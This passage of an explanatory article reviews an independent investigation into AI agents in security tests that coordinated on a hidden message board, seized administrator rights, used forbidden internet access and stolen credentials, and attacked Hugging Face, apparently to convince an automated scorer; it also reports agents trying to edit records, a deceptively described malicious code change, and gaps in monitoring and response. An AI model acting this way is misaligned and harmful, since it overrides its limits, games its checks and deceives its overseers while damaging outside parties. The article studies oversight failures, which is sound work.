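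The board may also have changed before anyone copied it. OpenAI made its copy on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the systems that ran Artifactory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents could by then read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempt. They consider a significant alteration unlikely, though they had no transcripts from 19 July, and about 7% of the transcripts they did have contained small falsified parts. Keeping a copy of the board where the agents could not reach it would have removed most of this doubt.

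### Reconstructing the time of each action

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover the timestamps within the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody could work out which agent had discovered something first and which had copied it.

The investigators estimated when each action took place from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by running a command that displays the date or receiving a web page with a fresh timestamp. They assumed the actions in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 240, they would estimate 14:05 for step 220. This estimate is wrong if one of those steps was a command that took eight minutes.

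To measure the error in their estimated times, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to occur close together, so the tests provide little evidence about the error in long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the investigators' estimates were within a few minutes.

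The reconstructed times are accurate enough to follow an attack that developed over days, but not to order two actions a minute apart. The method also depended on luck, because many of the known times came from internet access that the agents were not supposed to have. The investigators would have had fewer known times if the fleet had been isolated. If the logs had recorded a time with every event, as the schemas described earlier do, the investigators would not have needed to reconstruct the times.

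### Depending on analysis agents

The investigators searched all the transcripts 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. For each search, GPT-5.6 Sol read every section of every transcript, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up the context and wrote reports. Finally, the investigators checked selected passages by hand.

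The models had reduced billions of tokens to these reports, but the reports still ran to well over a thousand pages, more than three people could read in six days. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators had no time to read much of the final analysis.

METR describes several errors that the investigators noticed only after some time. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A search for agents that had considered warning a person about the cheating returned ten results, of which three to six were genuine. None of those agents went on to warn anyone. The investigators expect they missed other errors, because checking a passage often required a lot of context and the reports were hard to follow.

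The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

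A more basic problem is that about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The investigators did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They also point out that reading about agents that helped one another might make a model more inclined to do the same. A second model from another developer, or planted cases like those described earlier, could have partly checked the analysis.

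In response to these concerns, the investigators say they could not have done the work in the available time without AI, and the reading estimate above supports this. They also say that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, and that they are less sure of their findings than they would be for an incident small enough to investigate by hand.

The number of messages is much more reliable than the claim that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The number comes from pattern matching that anyone with the data could repeat, while the claim rests partly on a classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis agents found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, but they also found an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When they had to name one main motive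 for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate.

OpenAI and the investigators describe the agents' motive differently. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports the investigators' view that the agents could already generate the answers and mostly wanted to convince the scorer that they had obtained them legitimately. Both accounts depend on the agents' recorded reasoning, which can leave out what caused an action, so the records are much better evidence of what the agents did at Hugging Face than of why they did it.

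### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had detected some of this behaviour weeks before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tests many network connections to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

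OpenAI does not give the reasons for this advice. The alert was correct, it reached people, and they identified the cause, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. The failure was in the decision that followed, and probably also in how the finding reached others at the company.

On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had made Artifactory unavailable, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its security tests on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or how much communication between agents mattered. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Agents started a new board on 8 July. With a searchable record of the June alert that included the finding, the decision and the reason for it,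 the people who decided to resume the tests could have learned about the board.

OpenAI learned of its role only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents again. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company.

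Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Neither company had been able to identify the attacker from its own records, but the shared identifiers connected the two investigations within a day.

Axios describes the earlier alerts as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, accepting that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

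OpenAI now monitors agents with language models that read their reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. Before the attack, it had used such monitoring mainly for internal coding agents, and it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

This is plausible, because the first data leaked from Hugging Face's servers about 60 hours after the first message on the new board, and the agents' reasoning was not subtle. One wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. It says it used hindsight to improve its reviews of past runs, but does not say how much this knowledge helped the live system. It also gives no false-positive rate for the live system.

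An earlier page would have made a difference only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a page to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have required them to pause the run, provided the alert had counted as serious enough for a page. This change addresses the June failure more directly than the new monitoring does.

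### Whether the investigation was independent

Shortly before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published a proposal for how outside researchers should investigate incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access that METR considered necessary. The investigators received only part of it:

| METR's proposal | What the investigators had |
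| --- | --- |
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, many with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

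The proposal also allowed for narrower first investigations that could establish basic facts quickly, and this one fits that description. It covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the attack's origins in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not check it, so the account of the June alert comes from OpenAI alone.

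OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts of agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. It also removed details such as the number of container resets. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

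Critics objected to these terms soon after publication. Some considered the team far too small and the dates arbitrary, since the behaviour had begun earlier and continued later. Others argued that a report cannot be independent if the company under investigation can edit it and decide whether the investigators get access again. They wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that US transport accident investigators have, guaranteed by law if necessary. One critic thought the team should have withdrawn once it was clear that the agents had begun to coordinate before the period covered by the transcripts.

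The investigators had anticipated part of this criticism. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction. METR still stands by its substantive claims. It took no payment apart from the credits, and it praises OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked. OpenAI invited the team back twice after the first visit, and the team received the almost complete set of transcripts through the last invitation.

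The investigators' admission is a good reason to read the report's tone and emphasis with caution, but a weaker reason to doubt its completeness figures, since they published the finding that OpenAI's first selection had missed about 70% of the attack-related activity. The restrictions on scope matter more, because readers learn a lot about what the agents did in one week but get no outside assessment of why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

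Even the completeness check compared one set of OpenAI's records with another. Hugging Face has its own logs, and its forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Investigators could draw a random sample of those actions and look for each one in the agents' transcripts. This would test OpenAI's records against a log that OpenAI does not control and also reveal any agents that had joined the attack without using the message board.
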